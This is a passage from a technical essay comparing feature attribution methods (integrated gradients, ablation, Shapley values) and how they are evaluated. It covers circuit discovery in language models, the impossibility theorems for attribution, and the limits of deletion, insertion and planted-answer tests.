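$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

so that $\lambda$ is 1 for the original value, 0 halfway and −1 for the opposite value. Suppose a neuron is 6 for a true statement and 4 for the false one. Replacing it with 5 gives a dose of 0 and removes the distinction. Zero gives a dose of −5, which pushes the neuron five times as far past the midpoint as the false statement does. If the two values are 5.1 and 4.9, zero gives a dose of −50. The same zero ablation is therefore a very different intervention for each pair of statements, and the straight-line relation that Ahmad and colleagues found holds only between −1 and 1.

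Optimal ablation replaces a component's activation with a value found by training. In the version that Mueller and colleagues used, the value starts at the component's mean, and gradient descent adjusts it until the model performs the task as well as possible without the component's information. On the names task in GPT-2 small, EAP's distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.03 with activations from a changed prompt, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal values. On Qwen-2.5 the figures were much closer together, at 0.15, 0.18 and 0.16. The test used changed prompts, which favours the first method.

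The choice of changed prompt also determines what the experiment measures. Replacing the second "John" with "Sally" removes the clue that John is the giver, while replacing it with "Mary" makes John the right answer. The same head can receive different credit in the two experiments, and Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that different changed prompts for one task lead to systematically different circuits.

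### When ablation is the better choice

Single ablation measures exactly what happens when an engineer deletes a head, with one run of the model and no integral. The effects of different heads don't sum to the total, but that doesn't matter for this purpose, because nobody is dividing a total. The zeros for $a + b - ab$ are also correct, since deleting either component alone leaves the output unchanged.

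Ablation also avoids partial activations. A learned feature may be absent or clearly present in real text, and IG would then use slopes at partial strength, where the network's behaviour may be irrelevant. With activation patching, each component takes a value from a real prompt, an advantage that Mueller and colleagues mention. But the combination can still be artificial, because one head's activation comes from the changed prompt and the others from the original.

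Single ablation is misleading when a researcher adds up its results or uses them to decide which components can be removed together. Averaging ablation effects over random orders would account for interactions, but GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so even 100 orders take about 14,300 runs per prompt, compared with five gradients for EAP-IG. A practical compromise is to use gradients to choose a set of components and then ablate the whole set at once. This takes one more run and directly measures the set's joint effect, including any redundancy among its members.

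## Do the axioms ensure that an attribution predicts the network's behaviour?

Deleting a set of components and running the network shows how the network behaves without them. None of the axioms guarantees that an attribution gives similar information, though people often expect it to. For example, a large positive credit for a person's income doesn't guarantee that a slightly higher income would raise the score further. Functions of a single input are enough to show why.

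### One credit, any slope

Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and consider

$$f_s(x) = x + (s-1)(x^2 - x)$$

for any number $s$. Each of these functions is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, and its slope at the input is $s$. Since there is only one input, completeness gives it a credit of 1. IG, the Shapley value and every other complete method agree.

| Slope at $x = 1$ | Credit | Output at $x = 1.1$ |
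| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.88 |

Someone who sees only the credit can't tell whether raising the input would raise the output or lower it.

The same problem arises with more inputs. If $f$ is a sum $g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_d(x_d)$, then completeness, linearity and dummy fix each credit at $g_i(x_i) - g_i(x_i')$. Each $g_i$ can be one of the functions above, so we can't infer anything about the slopes from the credits. This argument needs dummy if linearity means only that credits for weighted sums add up. With two inputs, we could then set $A_1$ to the slope of $f$ in $x_1$ at the input and give $x_2$ the rest of the change in $f$. This rule is complete and linear and gives one slope exactly, but it violates dummy because it can give $x_2$ credit for a function that doesn't depend on $x_2$.

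### The impossibility theorems

Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim prove a general version in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal PNAS published in 2024. In their setting, a user has a yes-or-no question about the model near the input, such as whether the output rises when $x_1$ rises slightly, and answers it from the attribution alone. Two numbers describe how well this works:

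- Sensitivity is the lowest probability of answering yes among all models for which yes is correct.
- Specificity is the lowest probability of answering no among all models for which no is correct.

A user who ignores the attribution and says yes with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1-p$, which sum to 1. For a complete and linear attribution and a sufficiently rich class of models, no way of reading the attribution does better:

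$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Suppose two models have the same attribution, but the correct answer is yes for one and no for the other. The user must answer yes with the same probability $q$ for both, so sensitivity is at most $q$ and specificity at most $1-q$.

We can construct such a pair by choosing any behaviour we like near the input, then bending the function farther away until its value at the baseline, or its average over several baselines, produces the required credit. This works if the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the question is about and the models are flexible enough to join the two parts. Very little flexibility is needed. For example, a ReLU network with two hidden units can compute a function with slope $(1 - 0.1s)/0.9$ up to $x = 0.9$ and slope $s$ from there on, which also rises from 0 to 1.

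Bilodeau and colleagues apply their results to finding spurious features (inputs a model should not rely on) and to algorithmic recourse (telling people what they could change to reverse a decision about them). They also show that an attribution can have the opposite sign from the local effect, as in the last row of the table.

The theorem shows that satisfying completeness and linearity does not make an attribution method a reliable guide to how the model behaves near the input. Sarpong and Commey misread it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but IG satisfies both of these.

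Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. They plotted ROC curves, which show a test's rate of correct alarms at each rate of false alarms. Random guessing gives a diagonal line, and in some cases IG and SHAP, a popular tool for estimating Shapley values, stayed close to it. It is hard to say how common this is without a summary number such as the area under each curve.

### How typical is the worst case?

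One reply is that the theorem is about the worst model in a very large class. A rule that gives the right answer for 99% of trained networks can still have a sensitivity and specificity of zero, because one bad model can reduce the sensitivity to zero and another the specificity. If we know that a network belongs to a narrower class, we may learn more from its attributions.

For IG we can work out how much more. An input's IG credit divided by its change is its average slope along the straight line. If the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, this average differs from the slope at the input by at most

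$$\tfrac12 L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

For $f_s$ with $s = -1$, the slope changes by 4 per unit, so the error can be at most 2. The actual error is 2, since the credit per unit is 1 and the slope at the input is −1. With a baseline of 0.9 instead of 0, the credit is −0.08, or −0.8 per unit, which is much closer to the slope. A nearby baseline is therefore better for predicting the effect of a small change, even if a distant one, such as a black picture, is a better reference for other purposes.

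*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) studies the same question for whole classes of functions. All functions in a class that match the model's prediction at one input are considered first, then only those that also match the explanation are kept. The explanation is informative if, on some randomly drawn test points, the remaining functions can produce fewer patterns of outputs than before. This is a weak requirement, because ruling out a single pattern is enough.

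Gradients fail even this test for the class of all differentiable functions. Altering a function in a tiny neighbourhood of a point can change its gradient there without affecting its values at any of the test points. Limiting the size of the gradient doesn't help, but gradients become informative if how fast they can change is also limited.

SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The version of SHAP that Günther and colleagues study uses only the tree's overall average and its values at points that share at least one coordinate with the input. A deep enough tree can put every test point in its own tiny region that avoids those points. A tree of depth at most $K$ has at most $2^K$ different values and eventually runs out of regions, so SHAP becomes informative.

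These results also show that giving up completeness isn't enough to make an attribution predict the network's behaviour. *Prospector Heads* (2024) cites the impossibility theorems as a reason for designing an attribution method that is neither complete nor linear. But the gradient isn't complete either, and for a rich class of functions it gives us no information about how the function behaves away from the point where we calculate it.

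### Accounting for a change and forecasting a response

A more basic reply is that completeness is meant to divide up a change in output, not to predict other outputs. For every $f_s$, the output rises by 1 between the baseline and the input, and only one input variable changes, so giving that variable a credit of 1 is correct, whatever the output would be at 1.1.

An insurer's profit attribution works the same way. Suppose an insurer pays the first 50 million euros of storm claims each year and a reinsurer pays the rest. Claims rise from 10 million one year to 80 million the next, so the insurer's share rises from 10 million to 50 million, and the attribution assigns the 40 million increase to storms. That figure is correct even though another storm at the end of the second year would cost the insurer nothing more. To estimate what storms might cost next year, the insurer would revalue its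 business under new assumptions rather than extrapolate from the 40 million.

This reply to the theorems works only for people who use attributions to account for a past or hypothetical change. A bank that uses IG to advise a rejected applicant is making a forecast, and so is a researcher who uses it to decide which feature to alter.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that such users define their question first and then test the model directly. Checking whether an extra 5,000 euros of income would reverse a rejection takes one run of the model. To estimate how often small random changes would lower a score, one can try many such changes and count. By a standard bound, 18,445 independent trials give this share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however many input variables there are. For a margin of ten percentage points, 185 trials are enough. These numbers are for one question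 about one input, so someone who doesn't yet know what to ask may need many more trials.

### Testing attributions by deleting inputs

Researchers who compare attribution methods usually test them as a kind of prediction of the network's behaviour. Deletion tests replace the inputs in order of credit, and insertion tests restore them in that order. The score is the area under the resulting curve of outputs, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

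These tests use only the order of the credits, so they can't show whether the amounts are right. They also favour methods that measure the effect of deletion. For example, when $f = x_1^2x_2 + 0.2x_2$, the baseline is $(0,0)$ and the input is $(1,1)$, the output is 1.2. IG gives credits of 0.67 to $x_1$ and 0.53 to $x_2$, so it ranks $x_1$ first. Single ablation gives 1.0 and 1.2, and the Shapley value gives 0.5 and 0.7, so both rank $x_2$ first.

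| Test | $x_1$ ranked first (IG) | $x_2$ ranked first (ablation, Shapley) | Better ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output after deleting the top input | 0.2 | 0 | $x_2$ first |
| Output with only the top input restored | 0 | 0.2 | $x_2$ first |
| Fall after lowering the top input by 1% | 0.020 | 0.012 | $x_1$ first |

IG does worse on both standard tests, deletion and insertion, but its ranking is better for small changes. Doing well on both tests is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods that do best on deletion also do best on insertion, as Picard and colleagues prove for a linear model.

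*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that Value Zeroing should in theory be the best method on these tests, because it directly measures the effect of setting features to zero. That holds for the first deletion, but not always for the whole deletion curve. Suppose two words do the same job and a third adds a little, as in $f = \max(a,b) + 0.1c$, where each word is 1 if present and 0 if deleted. Deleting $a$ or $b$ alone changes nothing, so single ablation ranks $c$ first. Deleting $c$, $a$ and $b$ in that order leaves outputs of 1.0, 1.0 and 0. The Shapley value ranks $a$ and $b$ first, and deleting in its order leaves 1.1, 0.1 and 0, so the output falls much faster overall.

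A method can also train for the test. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained a network called Ra-NEM to produce rankings with good insertion and deletion curves. They compared it with other methods on 1,000 photographs and four image classifiers. The score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve:

| Method | How it works | Score |
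| --- | --- | --- |
| Ra-NEM | Trained on the curves | 0.494 |
| RISE | Hides random parts of the image | 0.422 |
| IG | Integrates gradients | 0.374 |
| Grad-SHAP | Averages gradients over random baselines | 0.343 |
| Saliency | Uses the gradient at the input | 0.294 |

Ra-NEM won although its scores give only a ranking and don't divide any change in output. It also needed to alter less of each image than RISE or IG before the classifier changed its answer. On one of the two classifiers in that test, Ra-NEM altered 21% of the image and IG 53%. But that test also works by deletion, so it doesn't provide independent support. Although Ra-NEM was trained for the test used in the main comparison, it came only fifth on one of the four classifiers there.

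### The baseline of the test

*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) compares 15 methods using nine measures, three collections of photographs and two classifiers. The table gives averages over the six combinations of collection and classifier. The last column shows how similar a method's attributions remain when it is applied to a different class, chosen at random. Lower is better.

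| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Similarity across classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IG, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.612 |
| Blur IG | 0.203 | 0.302 | 0.530 |
| Expected gradients | 0.174 | 0.372 | 0.478 |
| IG along paths from an image generator | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.585 |
| IG, one random-noise baseline | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.527 |
| IG, average of 16 noise baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.400 |

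Replacing the black baseline with noise more than halved the deletion score, even though the formula and the straight path stayed the same. Kavak and Wachinger conclude that earlier gains from image generators came mainly from their noise baselines, not their curved paths. They also shuffled the generator's baselines among the photographs so that none kept its matched noise pattern. This improved deletion scores in all twelve comparisons, which is evidence against the claim that matching noise to images by least effort gives better attributions.

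The test probably favours noise over black, because it replaces deleted pixels with the average colour of the training images, which is close to mid-grey, and the noise is centred on mid-grey too. Blur IG's results also suggest that tests favour baselines resembling their replacement pixels. It came first in Martino and Tschiatschek's benchmark, which blurred deleted pixels, but trailed expected gradients here. The two studies also used different images and classifiers, which may explain some of the difference.

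Different replacements can produce the same ranking. Møller and colleagues tried noise, zeros and blurring as replacements on one classifier, and Ra-NEM came first, RISE second and IG third each time, but RISE's lead over IG shrank from 0.128 with noise to 0.038 with blurring.

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that existing tests, including some deletion tests, often could not reliably distinguish established attribution methods from randomly generated maps. It proposes a new test whose rankings agree better with human preferences. But people may prefer a map because it outlines the object, even if the network didn't use that outline.

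Kavak and Wachinger found such maps. Guided Backprop, a method that modifies how gradients pass through ReLUs, placed its highest-scoring pixel on the object in 84% of images, compared with 71% for IG. Yet its maps were almost identical whichever class they were supposed to explain, with a similarity of 0.98. (They ran Guided Backprop on only one of the two classifiers, so its averages cover fewer cases than IG's.)

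### Random weights and planted answers

Another test replaces the network's weights with random ones, which should change any explanation of what the network learned. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) recounts a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that some methods gave similar explanations for trained and randomised models. In Møller and colleagues' version, the rank correlation between the two sets of attributions was 0.016 for IG and 0.015 for Grad-SHAP, so both passed easily. The test can expose a method that ignores the model. But passing doesn't show that a method describes the model correctly, because one that turned the weights into meaningless numbers would pass too.

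Researchers can approximate a correct answer by making a known edit to a text, then check whether attributions pick out the learned features that the edit changed. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this with 100 pairs of texts, each differing by a single edit. The score is the probability that a changed feature ranks above an unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance. IG and SHAP both scored 0.792 when the edit inserted something, but when it removed something, IG scored 0.509 and the better of two SHAP versions scored 0.520. The measured output moved in the expected direction in only 70% of the insertions and 77% of the removals, so the reference answers were themselves imperfect.

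Whether an attribution is correct also depends on the question it is meant to answer. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, discuss a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also rises with age, so a good model subtracts the effect of age from the reading. Suppose a patient's reading is 30 points above the reference, 20 because of the disease and 10 because of age. The model computes $30 - 10 = 20$, and IG and the Shapley value both credit 30 to blood pressure and −10 to age.

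Those credits correctly describe the calculation, but a doctor might conclude that being older protects against the disease. A deletion test would not reveal the mistake, because the model predicts less accurately without age and the test therefore confirms that age is important. Haufe and colleagues point out that deletion tests share this limitation with methods such as the Shapley value, because both remove inputs. They want researchers to state what an explanation is for, define a correct answer for that purpose, and only then design a method and test it on data built to have known answers.

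Planted answers are most useful for catching credit given to the wrong inputs. They can't settle whether IG or the Shapley value is right for $x_1^2x_2$, even though we know the function completely. Both inputs matter, so someone would have to decide before the test whether the planted answer should give $x_1$ ⅔ or ½ of the credit.
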